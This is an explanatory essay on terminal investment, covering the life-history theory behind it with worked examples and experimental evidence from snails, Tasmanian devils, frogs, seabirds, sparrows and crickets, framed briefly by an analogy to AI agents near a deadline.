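# Terminal investment: do animals near death, and AI agents near a deadline, rush in the same way?

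## Why an animal with little future should breed harder now

Terminal investment is the idea in evolutionary biology that an animal with little time left should put more effort into breeding now. An animal that is old, ill or badly hurt has few chances to breed again, so it loses little by putting more effort into the young it can have now, even if that shortens its life. Biologists have looked for this pattern in snails, insects, birds and mammals. Some animals show it, but others show reproductive restraint, breeding less when old or threatened to improve their chances of survival. An AI agent near a deadline faces a similar choice between finishing a task now and leaving it for later, when it may not get the chance.

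### What breeding costs

Life history theory, a branch of biology, studies how living things divide limited resources between growth, survival and breeding. Energy that goes into eggs cannot also go into fighting infection, and a parent collecting food for its chicks is not hiding from hawks. Biologists call the resulting loss the cost of reproduction, which Edward and Chapman (2011) define as a negative relationship between reproductive activity and later reproduction or lifespan. For example, female fruit flies that put more into egg production age faster and die sooner, according to *How Insects Balance Reproductive Output and Immune Investment*, a 2025 review. Pianka's *Optimal Reproductive Tactics* reports that in the rotifer *Asplanchna*, a microscopic water animal, the chance of survival and the number of offspring still to come both fall as present output rises.

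Reproductive effort is the share of its energy, time and safety that an animal spends on its current breeding attempt. Residual reproductive value is the number of offspring it can still expect after that attempt, allowing for the chance that it dies first. An animal that has a 60% chance of surviving, and would have 2.5 more offspring on average if it did, has a residual reproductive value of 1.5.

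Here, "should" means that natural selection favours the behaviour. Over many generations, selection can spread a policy, meaning a rule that turns what an animal senses into what it does. A policy of working harder to feed the young when the immune system is fighting something could spread without any bird having a notion of dying.

In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher defined reproductive value, roughly the future offspring that an individual of a given age can expect. In a passage that Pianka quotes, he asked what circumstances would make it advantageous to divert more resources into breeding. The American biologist George Williams predicted in 1966 that the less an animal can expect from the future, the more it should risk to breed now. Stearns (2011), in *George Christopher Williams*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, credits Williams with helping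 to found the study of life history evolution and with arguing that selection acts much more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups or species. That argument matters here because terminal investment concerns what benefits the individual parent, not the species. The term "terminal investment" came from Clutton-Brock (1984), in *Reproductive effort and terminal investment in iteroparous animals*, a review that used deer as its example of animals that breed more than once. The evidence from old red deer has proved hard to interpret.

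"Terminal investment" first described a rise in reproductive effort with age at the end of life. Biologists now apply the term to everything from cells to behaviour, which has left its meaning somewhat ambiguous, according to *Predicting the Future*, a 2019 review of how parents respond to stress. A workable definition is a rise in present reproductive effort because residual reproductive value has fallen, whatever the cause. Williams applied the same reasoning to differences between species, predicting lower effort where adults live longer. Charnov (2005), in *Reproductive effort is inversely proportional to average adult life span*, made this quantitative, predicting that effort halves when adult lifespan doubles.

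### The rule

Let e stand for effort, running from 0 (the animal skips breeding) to 1 (it holds nothing back). Let b(e) be the number of offspring that this effort yields now, s(e) the chance that the animal survives to breed again, and V the number of offspring it will have later if it does survive. The total it can expect from here on is

W = b(e) + s(e)V

The second term is the residual reproductive value. Adding the two terms gives a later offspring the same weight as a present one. Pianka points out that this holds in a population of stable size, but in a growing population later offspring count for less.

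Now let the animal raise its effort by a sliver. It gains some offspring at once, at the rate b′(e), the slope of b. It also becomes a little less likely to survive, and loses later offspring at the rate −s′(e)V. While the gain is larger than the loss, more effort pays. Once the loss is larger, the animal has gone too far. The best effort lies where the two are equal:

b′(e) = −s′(e)V

For such an intermediate balance point to exist, each extra unit of effort has to bring less than the last. Real parents do face such limits. Pianka describes an experiment in which a researcher added a second chick to each of 18 Laysan albatross nests. After three and a half months, 5 of the 36 chicks were alive, compared with 12 of 18 in nests with a single chick, because the parents could not find enough food for two. If each extra unit of effort brought more than the last, intermediate effort would be the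 worst choice, and the animal would do best to spend either nothing or everything on breeding. Pianka uses this reasoning to explain "big-bang" breeders such as the Pacific salmon, which breed once and die.

Numbers make the rule easier to see. Suppose that b = 2√e, that s = 0.8(1 − e), and that V = 2.5. An animal that skips breeding then has an 80% chance of surviving, and one that holds nothing back certainly dies. Its expected total is

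W = 2√e + 2(1 − e)

The gain from a little more effort is 1/√e, which shrinks as effort grows. The loss is always 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The two are equal when √e = 0.5, so the best effort is 0.25. At that level the animal has one offspring now and a 60% chance of having 2.5 more, and W = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

Then the animal catches an illness it can do nothing about, which halves its survival at every level of effort, to 0.4(1 − e). The illness doesn't affect its ability as a parent, so the gain from extra effort is still 1/√e. The loss falls from 2 to 1, because the animal has only half as much future to risk. The gain now exceeds the loss at every level of effort below 1, so the best effort rises to 1. The animal has two offspring, dies, and scores W = 2.0. At its old effort of 0.25, it would have scored 1 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.75.

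| Effort | Offspring now | Total if healthy | Total if ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

By changing its effort, the ill animal recovers only 0.25 of the 0.75 offspring it would otherwise have lost. The jump to all-out effort depends partly on the round numbers chosen here. If the illness cut survival by only a quarter, to 0.6(1 − e), the best effort would be about 0.44. Near the bottom of the right-hand column, an ill animal at 0.75 does almost exactly as well as one at 1. Selection would therefore act only weakly on exactly how hard a dying animal breeds, and a good deal of variation would not be surprising.

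### What the rule takes for granted

If effort now does no harm later, the loss term is zero, every animal should already be breeding as hard as it can, and bad news about the future changes nothing. The evidence for this harm within a species is weaker than its central place in the theory would suggest. The usual test in birds is to add chicks to a nest or remove them and see how the parents fare. *Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) drew 313 estimates from 62 such studies of 31 species. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) pooled 58 results on parental survival from manipulated broods with 20 from birds that kept the clutch they had laid. Each extra chick cut the parents' odds of surviving the year by about 5%, which would lower a 50% chance of survival to roughly 49%, and the margin of error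 included no effect at all. The effect was distinguishable from zero only when the analysis measured added chicks as a proportion of the species' usual brood, and it was largest in species that lay few eggs.

Among the birds left alone, by contrast, parents with larger clutches survived better. A bird in good condition on a good territory can raise more young and still survive well, so comparing productive and unproductive parents tends to hide the harm done by extra effort. Winder and colleagues conclude that, within a species, raising more young barely reduces survival until something pushes a parent beyond its normal range of effort. This counts somewhat against terminal investment, at least in birds, since an animal with little to lose by extra effort has little reason to wait for an illness before making it. The idea could still hold, because the harm may fall on later breeding as well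 as on survival, and may build up over time. Winder and colleagues mention that jackdaws suffered from enlarged broods only when researchers enlarged them in successive years.

The animal must also be able to sense that its prospects have changed. Duffield, Bowers and colleagues (2017), in *A dynamic threshold model for terminal investment*, list possible internal cues (age and bodily condition) and external ones (food shortage, predators and infection). These cues can be false. In the worked example, a healthy animal that goes all out in response to a false alarm gets 2.0 instead of 2.5, a loss of 0.5, while an ill animal that ignores a true alarm loses 0.25. If the cue is right half the time, the best response is again a partial effort of about 0.44, and going all out would do worse than ignoring the cue.

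Duffield and colleagues also explain why animals would evolve to adjust their breeding effort to cues of danger. Selection favors this flexibility when the danger varies between places and individuals. If every member of a population faces the same threat, selection can instead fix the breeding schedule, as it has in animals and plants that breed in a single season and die.

The example also assumes that the animal cannot fight the illness. Biologists had long expected a sick animal to move resources from breeding to defence, and the same formula gives that result for an illness that rest and a strong immune response can beat. If illness makes effort twice as dangerous, so that s = 0.8(1 − 2e), the best effort drops from 0.25 to about 0.06.

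The animal's best effort depends on how much of its future each extra bit of effort puts at risk, so the common rule "less future, more effort" is slightly loose. Suppose a new predator lowers the animal's chance of surviving by 0.1, however hard it breeds. Its residual reproductive value falls, but the loss per unit of extra effort is still 2 and the best effort is still 0.25. Terminal investment follows when the threat shrinks the part of the future that the animal could have saved by holding back.

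McNamara, Houston and colleagues (2009), in *Deterioration, death and the evolution of reproductive restraint in late life*, raise a deeper objection. In their model, an animal's breeding, risk of death and rate of wear all depend on its physical condition instead of its age. Under broad conditions, the model predicts that animals should invest less in breeding as they grow older. Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance in reproductive investment*, explain that this is because accumulated damage may limit an animal's life more than the passage of time does, and breeding adds damage. If so, a worn animal that breeds hard shortens its life, and most animals under threat would do better to put less into breeding. In the worked example, the loss from extra effort would then grow as the body fails, instead of shrinking as the simple rule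 assumes.

### What an experiment has to show

To demonstrate terminal investment convincingly, a study must show that a parent increased its effort, that the increase harmed the parent, and that there is good reason to think the cue caused the increase, and each of these is harder to show than it sounds.

Biologists often estimate reproductive effort from the weight of eggs or young relative to the parent's body, which Pianka calls a crude first approximation. A fat female lizard just out of her winter rest may lay a large first clutch with little sacrifice, then strain her reserves to produce a smaller one later in the year. Counting eggs would wrongly suggest that the first clutch took more effort. Pianka suggests measuring effort by its effect on later breeding. In *Costs of Reproduction and Terminal Investment by Females in a Semelparous Marsupial*, Fisher and Blomberg (2011) similarly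 require that mothers invest more in their young as they age and that this investment reduce their own fitness. They add that clear evidence of both has rarely been found. A parent that produces more young without harming its own fitness may simply be a better parent, or a better-fed one.

When age is the cue, cause is hard to establish because researchers can't assign ages to animals at random. Duffield and colleagues give other reasons why older animals might breed better. Poor breeders may die young, so the old animals left in the sample were good breeders all along. Breeders also improve with practice, and in hoofed mammals social rank often rises with age. A fall in breeding success with age is also hard to interpret, because a body that is wearing out would cause one whether or not the animal was trying harder.

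Infection gives the experimenter more control, but Foo and colleagues point out that a sick animal may lay fewer eggs even while putting more of its remaining strength into them, which would look like restraint. A live parasite may also alter its host's breeding in ways that benefit the parasite. Many researchers therefore simulate infection by injecting dead germs, a vaccine or another harmless substance that triggers the immune system without causing disease. The animal receives the cue with as little of the damage as possible, though an immune response uses energy too. Any rise in effort is then much more likely to be a response to the cue, but the researcher still has to follow the parent for long enough to find out what harm the extra effort did.

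## Snails that lay more eggs before a parasite sterilises them

The blood fluke *Schistosoma mansoni*, a parasitic flatworm, causes schistosomiasis in humans. Its larvae hatch from eggs in human faeces, enter the freshwater snail *Biomphalaria glabrata*, multiply there, and some weeks later release a swimming stage that infects people. They also castrate the snail, which may go on living and shedding larvae for months while laying almost no eggs.

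Under the rule b′(e) = −s′(e)V, castration is a simpler case than a fatal illness. V, the number of later offspring a surviving snail can expect, drops to nearly zero however carefully the snail looks after itself. Extra effort then sacrifices almost no future offspring, so an infected snail should lay as many eggs as it can in the weeks before the parasite sterilises it.

In 1981 the biologists Minchella and LoVerde reported that infected snails lay more eggs for a time and then stop. Duffield and colleagues count this among the first discoveries of a parasite raising its host's reproductive effort. Minchella and LoVerde called it fecundity compensation, because the host breeds more now to make up for the breeding the parasite will prevent later. Many biologists use the term interchangeably with terminal investment, though strictly it describes the extra eggs and not what the snail gives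 up to lay them.

### The egg counts

In *Lack of trade-offs in host offspring produced during fecundity compensation*, Davis, Vannatta and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 90 snails about ten weeks old. They randomly chose 50 and kept each in a small well with five fluke larvae for 24 hours. They handled the other 40 the same way, but without larvae. Every snail then lived alone in a jar with unlimited lettuce and a piece of Styrofoam to lay eggs on. The team counted the eggs under a microscope each week. From the fourth week, they also put the snails under a bright light for an hour at a time to check for emerging larvae. Larvae emerged from 37 snails, and the team compared these with the 40 unexposed ones.

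In the first week, infected snails were no more likely to lay than uninfected snails, but those that did lay produced more eggs. They were still laying more in the second week. By the third week, infected snails were more likely to lay but produced fewer eggs in total, and by the fourth week they had almost stopped laying.

Davis and colleagues had expected the extra eggs to be of poorer quality. About 82% of eggs from infected parents hatched, against 88% from uninfected parents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share that grew to adult size was 1.7% in one group and 1.6% in the other. This growth comparison is a weak test because the young had only five weeks to reach 9 millimetres, and few did. So the extra eggs were probably about as good as ordinary ones, at least when the parents had all the food they wanted.

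The experiment doesn't show how laying extra eggs affected the snails. Davis and colleagues suggest that the effort may help explain why infected snails die younger, but the fluke also harms its host in other ways, so we can't tell from an infected snail's early death how much egg-laying contributed to it.

Snails that are exposed to the parasite but escape infection are more informative. In an earlier experiment, *Increased oviposition and growth in immature Biomphalaria glabrata*, researchers exposed 14-week-old snails that had not yet begun to lay and counted their eggs for 35 days. The exposed group as a whole laid more than unexposed controls in the third and fourth weeks. The infected snails laid more than controls on days 22 to 28 and fewer on days 29 to 35, while those that escaped infection laid more over the whole 35 days. The rise came later than in the experiment by Davis and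 colleagues, perhaps because these snails were still immature when exposed.

Researchers can choose which snails to expose to the parasite but not which become infected, so the exposed snails that stayed uninfected may have been healthier snails that would have laid more eggs anyway. The exposed snails as a whole also laid more eggs than the controls, and this comparison avoids the problem.

The exposed snails had also grown larger than the controls by day 28. This fits poorly with terminal investment, which predicts that laying extra eggs reduces growth, upkeep or later breeding. The exposed snails were either eating more or cutting back on something that nobody measured.

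In his doctoral thesis, *Ecological Aspects of Host-Parasite Coevolution and Their Implications in the Genetic Control*, Minchella found a similar rise in egg-laying in a second species, *Biomphalaria alexandrina*, when he exposed it to the strain of fluke it had evolved with. In both species the extra eggs made up for only part of the expected loss. He notes that early eggs are worth most when the snail population is growing, which agrees with Pianka's point that later offspring count for less in a growing population.

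Not every snail responds like this. When researchers infected *Biomphalaria pfeifferi*, a close relative, with the same fluke, egg-laying declined until the fifth week, according to *The Life Histories of Intermediate Hosts and Parasites*. The infected snails laid 368 eggs and the uninfected ones 3,219. Survival at seven weeks was 35% for infected snails and 51% for uninfected ones, a gap far too small to explain a ninefold difference in eggs. Dar, Vignoles and colleagues (2014) exposed a different snail, *Radix natalensis*, to a liver fluke. The snails that escaped infection laid about as many eggs as the controls, and the infected ones laid fewer. Fecundity compensation therefore seems to depend on the pairing of snail and parasite, and perhaps on age and laboratory conditions.

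### The snail's response, the parasite's doing, or an accident

If the rise in egg-laying in *B. glabrata* is real, it could be an evolved response in which the snail senses the infection and lays while it still can. The parasite could also be manipulating the snail's breeding to its own advantage. Or the rise could be a side effect of illness that helps neither of them, such as a hormonal disturbance that releases eggs.

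Manipulation by the fluke is a weak explanation for the extra eggs, because they use up material that the fluke could turn into larvae. Manipulation explains castration much better. In *Different metazoan parasites, different transcriptomic responses, with new insights on parasitic castration*, Lu, Bu and colleagues (2024) measured which snail genes were active after infection. Within two days, when the larvae were still tiny, many of the genes for making sperm and some of those for making eggs were already less active. Parasites that small cannot have drained much energy, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the fluke interferes directly with the snail's reproductive system.

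Lu and colleagues also found a hint of the opposite effect. A gene for the precursor of a hormone that triggers egg release became more active on days 2 and 8, and they suggest that the snail may detect the parasite and try to lay its eggs sooner. This increased activity is a plausible mechanism for fecundity compensation, but it had no visible result in this study. The snails were juveniles when they were exposed to the parasite, and none of the infected ones laid any eggs. There were also only three snails for each combination of parasite and day.

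In the same study, Lu and colleagues infected other snails with a roundworm that usually kills its host within about six weeks. At 40 days, many of the reproductive genes that the fluke had turned down were more active than in healthy adults. They propose that the dying snails were making a final attempt to breed. But genes for the proteins that surround the eggs were less active, and these snails laid no eggs either. Gene activity that produces no eggs is weak evidence for terminal investment, because selection can favour a final effort to breed only if it produces young.

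Several observations would help to separate the explanations:

- If snails lay more after meeting larvae that never develop, a growing parasite can't be causing the rise. The uninfected snails in the earlier experiment come close to showing this, although a larva that entered and died could have released something first.
- If the parasite is in charge, flukes should produce more larvae in snails that lay many extra eggs than in similar snails that lay few. If the snail is in charge, they should produce the same number or fewer.
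- If the rise is a mere side effect, its size should have little to do with what the snail stands to lose. An evolved policy should produce a larger rise in snails that have many later eggs to lose. Old snails, with few left, should already be laying close to their limit, so infection should raise their output less.
- An infected snail that lays extra eggs should leave more surviving young over its whole life than an equally infected snail that doesn't. An experimenter could test this by blocking the hormone.

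The last of these matters most, because a response can follow a cue closely without benefiting the animal. On present evidence, the best of the three explanations for the extra eggs is that laying them is the snail's own strategy. They could still be a side effect, because an immune reaction to a dead larva could disrupt the snail's hormones as easily as a reaction to a live one.

### Tasmanian devils that breed a year early

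The Tasmanian devil, a meat-eating marsupial, normally breeds several times. A contagious facial cancer, which spreads when devils bite each other, has cut populations by up to 80%. *Life-history change in disease-ravaged Tasmanian devil populations* (Jones, Cockburn and colleagues, 2008) described an abrupt shift from repeated breeding towards breeding only once. Before the disease, 0% to 12.5% of one-year-old females bred at the sites studied. Afterwards, 13% to 83% bred at four sites, according to Live Science's *Tasmanian Devils Fight Cancer with Sex*.

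The shift towards a single breeding attempt does not require a change in behaviour, because a female that dies before her second season has only one chance to breed. But the deaths of older animals cannot by themselves raise the share of one-year-olds that breed, so earlier breeding means that something about the one-year-olds has changed.

Selection could explain why Tasmanian devils began breeding earlier after the disease emerged, but the timing suggests otherwise. Females that wait until age two to breed often die first, so any inherited tendency to start early should spread. *The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers*, a review, reports a 16-fold rise in first-year breeding at some sites and treats the devils' response as an example of rapid evolution. However, *Life-history trade-offs and reproductive strategies in Tasmanian devils following disease-induced population decline* (Strickland,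 Jones and colleagues, 2025) notes that about 40% of one-year-old females were already breeding in the first two years after the disease emerged. The study followed 253 females on the Freycinet Peninsula from 2003 to 2021, and the figure stayed at around 40%.

Selection had 18 years to raise that figure, but the timing of births may have hindered it. Females that breed at one usually give birth in about May, while older mothers give birth in February or March. The daughters of early breeders are therefore younger and smaller when the next season comes, and probably too small to breed early themselves. But a jump within two years followed by a plateau looks more like individual females adjusting to new conditions than a population evolving.

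It is much less clear that the devils were adjusting to the risk of death. With fewer devils competing for food, young females grew faster, and *Isotopic niche variation in Tasmanian devils Sarcophilus harrisii* suggests this is probably why almost half now mature after their first year. Strickland and colleagues found that heavier females were more likely to breed, which fits this explanation. They found no clear link between having the tumour and the chance of breeding, but the margin of error was very wide. The cancer mainly affects animals aged two or more, so most of the early breeders were presumably healthy and would have needed some outside cue that they had little time left. Strickland and colleagues do not settle whether the cause was a higher risk of death or more food.

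An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving extra food to young females in a population without the disease. If they bred at age one, food could explain most of the early breeding without the threat of death. Without such a test, the devils show that a population's breeding changed after a deadly disease arrived, but they are a poor example of terminal investment.

### Frogs with a deadly fungus

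The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* has devastated amphibian populations around the world. *Predicting the Future* summarises studies in which infected frogs of several species made more eggs or sperm, and a larger share of those cells were mature. The review doesn't say how large the increase was. Because the change happens within individual infected animals, neither selection nor lower population density is needed to explain it.

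The extra eggs and sperm may not produce more tadpoles, and the review does not settle whether the frogs benefit or the fungus merely disturbs their reproductive organs. It is somewhat easier to imagine the fungus manipulating the frogs than the parasite manipulating the snails. The fungus spreads through water, where many frogs gather to mate, so it might spread more if the frogs are readier to breed.

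If the frogs do benefit, their response could slow the evolution of resistance. A frog that breeds before the fungus kills it still passes on its genes, so resistant frogs gain less of an advantage. Minchella made a similar argument about snails. Resistant snails exist but do not take over, and he thought fecundity compensation might be part of the reason, because it makes up for some of the eggs an infected snail can no longer lay.

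### When a weak animal looks like a cautious one

Foo and colleagues warn that a sick animal can try harder and still lay fewer eggs. Suppose that an illness halves survival at every level of effort, as in the earlier worked example, and also weakens the parent so that any given effort yields 40% fewer young. The number of young is now 1.2√e instead of 2√e. The gain from a little more effort is 0.6/√e and the loss is 1, so the best effort is where √e = 0.6. The best effort has risen from 0.25 to 0.36, but the number of young has fallen from 1 to 0.72. Anyone counting only the young would wrongly conclude that the animal had held back.

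The snails may be a real case of terminal investment. Those that were exposed to the fluke but escaped infection laid more eggs than controls for five weeks, while infected snails laid more for only one week, then fewer. Perhaps both groups had the same strategy and only the uninfected snails were healthy enough to keep it up. But a sick animal that breeds less might instead be saving its strength to recover. Egg counts from diseased animals can't show which explanation is right, so a simulated infection is a better test.

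## Sparrows and boobies given a false infection

Researchers often simulate an infection in a bird by injecting a vaccine or lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the cell wall of bacteria such as *Escherichia coli*. Nothing multiplies inside the bird, so no disease weakens it and no parasite interferes with its breeding, as the fluke does in snails. According to Foo and colleagues, nonlethal immune challenges made up as much as 90% of the experiments that Duffield and colleagues reviewed.

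But the immune response still burdens the birds. After a dose of lipopolysaccharide, they move and eat less for some hours or days, as Martínez-Flores, Montoya and Torres (2024) explain in *An immune challenge induces a decline in parental effort*, and in blackbirds the effects can last 20 days. In the earlier worked example, suppose reacting to the injection reduces by a fifth the number of young that any given effort produces. The animal would then have to raise its effort from 0.25 to about 0.39, an increase of more than half, to have as many young as before.

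A rise in breeding after a simulated infection is much better evidence than a fall, because the energy spent on the immune response could explain a fall but not a rise.

The immune response also makes it hard to tell what caused any later harm. Foo and colleagues treat these injections as posing no real threat to survival, but Martínez-Flores and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which parents with an activated immune system were less likely to survive in the long run. If an injected bird breeds hard and dies young, either the extra effort or the immune response could have killed it. To tell which, a researcher would have to inject a group of birds, prevent half of them from making the extra effort, and compare how long the two halves lived.

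Researchers usually inject the control birds with salt solution, so that both groups go through the same capture and handling. The needle makes a small wound, which may set off a weak immune response. Foo and colleagues expected this to raise breeding effort slightly in some control groups, which would make terminal investment look smaller than it is.

### Sparrows that lost their eggs

Bonneaud, Mazuc and colleagues (2004), in *Terminal investment induced by immune challenge and fitness traits*, caught wild female house sparrows that had just finished laying their first clutch. They injected them with either salt solution or a vaccine against Newcastle disease, a viral infection of birds, and then took away all the eggs. A female that loses her clutch can lay a replacement or save her strength for later.

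Vaccinated females were more likely than controls to lay a replacement clutch, and the difference in egg number between their first and replacement clutches was also greater. Bonneaud and colleagues interpret this pattern as terminal investment.

The injection was well timed because each female had already laid her first clutch, which gives a baseline for her normal output. Laying again is a more direct measure of effort than most in this field, because the female lays the eggs herself. The number of chicks that leave the nest also depends on her mate, the weather and predators.

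The result for the chicks is less clear. In the original study, the vaccine's effect on the length of the chicks' lower legs depended on their age, and its effect on their weight depended on the mother's own weight. Foo and colleagues, who call the experiment a landmark, say more simply that vaccinated mothers produced heavier and larger nestlings. These conditional effects are weaker support than a plain increase would be, because a study that measures several traits and tests them in combination is more likely to find a pattern by chance.

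Bonneaud and colleagues also tested whether the response depended on a female's Mhc genes, which help the immune system recognise invaders. They found no sign that it did, although nestlings survived better where these genes were more varied. Comparing females with good and poor prospects of breeding again would have been more informative, because terminal investment predicts a stronger response from those with poor prospects. A hormonal side effect, which is as possible here as in the snails, would not obviously produce that difference.

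Bonneaud and colleagues describe the response as costly, and producing a second clutch surely strains a small bird. But their main results concern eggs and chicks. Fisher and Blomberg's stricter standard requires that the second clutch reduce the mother's own survival or later breeding.

### Old boobies that did better when injected

The blue-footed booby is a long-lived seabird in which both parents care for the young. In *Senescent birds redouble reproductive effort when ill*, Velando, Drummond and Torres (2006) studied males on Isla Isabel, a Mexican island in the Pacific. A male's breeding success rises early in life and later declines steadily. The researchers injected mature and old males with lipopolysaccharide before their mates laid eggs.

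The injection lowered breeding success among mature males but raised it by 98% among old males. Velando and colleagues conclude that old males with poor prospects raise their effort when something threatens those prospects, and that younger males with good prospects do not. Older animals have fewer chances left to breed, so a smaller threat should be enough to trigger terminal investment.

Comparing old males with and without the injection isolates its effect, because the early deaths of poor breeders and the benefits of practice affect both groups equally. This avoids much of the trouble with evidence from old animals. But the researchers could not assign age, so the contrast between mature and old males might come from something else that changes with age, such as the kind of mate a male has.

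Velando and colleagues inferred a father's effort from his breeding success. They had some grounds for this, because a father's care affects how well the brood does, but a later experiment on a closely related species showed that success does not always reflect effort.

Martínez-Flores and colleagues caught 61 incubating pairs of brown boobies on Isla Larga in western Mexico in 2016. They randomly assigned 41 pairs to the treatment and 20 to the control group. One parent in each treated pair received lipopolysaccharide and a second dose ten days later. One parent in each control pair received salt solution on the same schedule. After the chicks hatched, seven observers who did not know which pairs had been treated watched the nests from a few metres away, roughly every five days, until the chicks were 30 days old.

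The treated parents preened their chicks and responded to begging with food about half as often as control parents did. Their mates fed the chicks more, and the chicks grew as well as those in control nests, so weighing the chicks alone would have shown no effect.

Many nests failed before the observers could watch them, leaving 19 treated and 11 control nests for the comparison of care. During incubation, 15 of the 41 treated pairs and 4 of the 20 control pairs lost their nests, a difference that chance could explain. The estimate of "about half" is therefore rough. The drop in care was still visible weeks after the injections, which the birds had received on average 28 and 18 days before hatching. Oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that damage cells, is unlikely to explain the drop, because the treated parents' blood showed no increase in that damage. The parents may have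 been holding back effort, or the immune response may have weakened them in a way that the blood tests didn't measure.

The mates of the old blue-footed males probably did not produce the 98% rise by covering for them. When a mate makes up for a weakened partner, as in the brown boobies, the nest at best returns to normal. To nearly double the nest's success, she would have to do far more than that, and do it for old males but not for mature ones.

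Courtship might also explain the old males' success, since the injections came before laying. *Enhanced male coloration after immune challenge increases reproductive potential* describes an experiment in which male blue-footed boobies received a diphtheria–tetanus vaccine during courtship. On average they put more into their sexual signals than control males and lost more weight, and their mates' breeding changed too. If old males did the same, they would have made the extra effort before there were any chicks to feed. However, lipopolysaccharide has had the opposite effect on colour in this species, making males less attractive, particularly old ones, so courtship is an uncertain explanation.

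The rise is puzzlingly large. In the worked example, an animal has to quadruple its effort to double its young, so a male that doubled his output could not have been giving more than a quarter of his maximum effort beforehand. A healthy animal that can expect 2.5 later offspring gives exactly a quarter. An old male with a poor future should already have been working much harder, leaving him little room to raise his output.

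At least two explanations are possible. Old males may normally hold back, as the model by McNamara and colleagues predicts for worn animals, and the false infection may have made them stop. Or success may rise much more steeply with effort than the worked example assumes. If a chick starves below a certain amount of food and survives above it, a father who brings slightly more fish could turn a failed nest into a successful one. A 98% rise in success would then need only a small rise in effort.

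Seabird nests also fail at very different rates from year to year. Among unmanipulated brown boobies in the Marietas Islands, 11% of nests failed during incubation in one year and 51% in another. When most nests in a group fail, a few extra chicks can double the average, so a percentage rise from a low base is easy to overrate. The 98% rise needs to be repeated in other years.

### What "confirmation" can mean for one species

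Velando and colleagues describe their result as "confirmation of the terminal investment hypothesis" in their paper's subtitle, though they note that earlier tests had given contradictory results. Their experiment gives good reason to think that a false sign of illness can make old male blue-footed boobies more successful breeders. It doesn't settle whether animals in general respond this way, which depends on how well the hypothesis predicts which animals will respond.

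That prediction is the best part of the booby experiment, because a theory that allows an injected animal to breed more, less or the same amount fits almost any result. Velando and colleagues used age as an independent sign of a male's prospects, and found that breeding increased where prospects were poor and decreased where they were good. An increase at every age would have been weaker support, because a stimulating side effect of lipopolysaccharide could have caused it.

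Results from other birds are hard to interpret without that kind of measure. In *The cost of an immune response*, female blue tits that received a diphtheria–tetanus vaccine fed their nestlings less often than females that received salt solution. The brown boobies also reduced their care, but the analysis of their feeding accounted for the chicks' begging but not the parents' age. If most of those parents were in their prime, the result agrees with the fall in success among mature male blue-footed boobies. *Sex-biased terminal investment in offspring induced by maternal immune challenge* reports no harm to reproduction in female house wrens that received lipopolysaccharide. Across species, simulated infections do not increase breeding on average.

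In pied flycatchers, the evidence for terminal investment depends partly on what counts as effort. *Does sickness boost bird reproductive success*, a 2026 blog post from the British Ornithologists' Union, describes an experiment in which females injected with lipopolysaccharide were more successful at raising chicks to fledging, and interprets this as terminal investment. The injected mothers sat on their eggs for shorter spells and took shorter breaks. They may have been working harder, since they travelled back and forth more often, or just restless because they felt unwell.

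Tree swallows are the hardest case to reconcile with the booby result, because they show the opposite pattern with age. In preliminary results in *Consequences of immunosenescence in the wild*, older females given lipopolysaccharide lost more weight and visited their nests less than younger ones. The researchers had expected an immune response to put more strain on older birds, whose immune systems work less well. If the same is true of boobies, the old males on Isla Isabel bred more successfully than the mature males despite being under greater strain, so the energy used by the immune response cannot explain why they did better.

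## Crickets of two ages given rising doses of dead bacteria

In *Age-dependent variation in the terminal investment threshold in male crickets*, Duffield, Hampton and colleagues (2018) varied both age and dose in decorated crickets, whose adults live for about three to four weeks in the wild. Varying both takes hundreds of animals, but it can show how serious a threat has to be before animals of each age change their behaviour. The booby experiment couldn't show this because it compared two ages at only one dose.

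A male cricket has to call to attract females. Calling uses energy, attracts predators and parasitic flies, weakens the immune system and speeds up ageing. The time a male spends calling is therefore a fair measure of his reproductive effort, though not of how many young he fathers.

### Calling time at five levels of threat

As each male became an adult, the researchers randomly assigned him to be tested at either one week or three weeks. This comes much closer to assigning age at random than studies of wild seabirds can. The old group may still have been hardier than average, because males that died before three weeks were never tested.

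The researchers left some males of each age alone and injected the rest with either salt solution or about 1,000, 100,000 or 1 million heat-killed *Escherichia coli*. Each of the ten groups had 50 to 53 males, 508 in all. Over the next two nights, a microphone in the lid of each male's box checked every two seconds whether he was calling.

Neither age nor dose clearly affected whether a male called at all. Among those that called, untreated old males called for a little over a quarter as long as untreated young ones. But old males called about twice as long as young males after the middle dose, and about six times as long after the highest. The table shows calling time as a multiple of the time for untreated males of the same age, calculated from the coefficients that Duffield and colleagues report.

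| Injection | Young males | Old males |
|---|---|---|
| Salt solution | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 dead bacteria | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 dead bacteria | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 million dead bacteria | 0.25 | 5.6 |

These multiples are rough. The highest dose raised the ratio of old crickets' calling time to young crickets' about 22-fold, with a margin of error from about 3-fold to 140-fold.

Young males called much less after the highest dose but about as long as usual after the middle one, and chance could easily explain the smaller drops. These estimates don't support Duffield and colleagues' conclusion that young males reduced their calling at every dose. The experiment is good evidence that old and young males respond differently, but weaker evidence that young males hold back.

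Old males injected with salt solution alone also seem to have called about three times as long as untreated old males, though this too could be chance. Old males given the middle and highest doses called only about 2.6 and 1.8 times as long as those given salt solution. Duffield and colleagues used untreated males as the baseline because the needle wound may itself be a cue of danger, as in the injected birds. That is reasonable, but it means the needle may account for much of the old males' response. In a separate check on 18 males, dead bacteria more than doubled the number of immune cells in the blood, while salt solution did not raise it, so if old males did react to the salt injection, it was probably to the wound or the handling.

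If the old males were diverting resources from defence to calling, their immune systems should have weakened. The researchers treated another 230 males in the same way and measured how well their blood stopped bacteria from growing. The dose made no clear difference, and the old males' blood was better at stopping growth overall. The test covers only one part of the immune system, and the researchers had to use a bacterium other than *E. coli*, on which the blood had no measurable effect.

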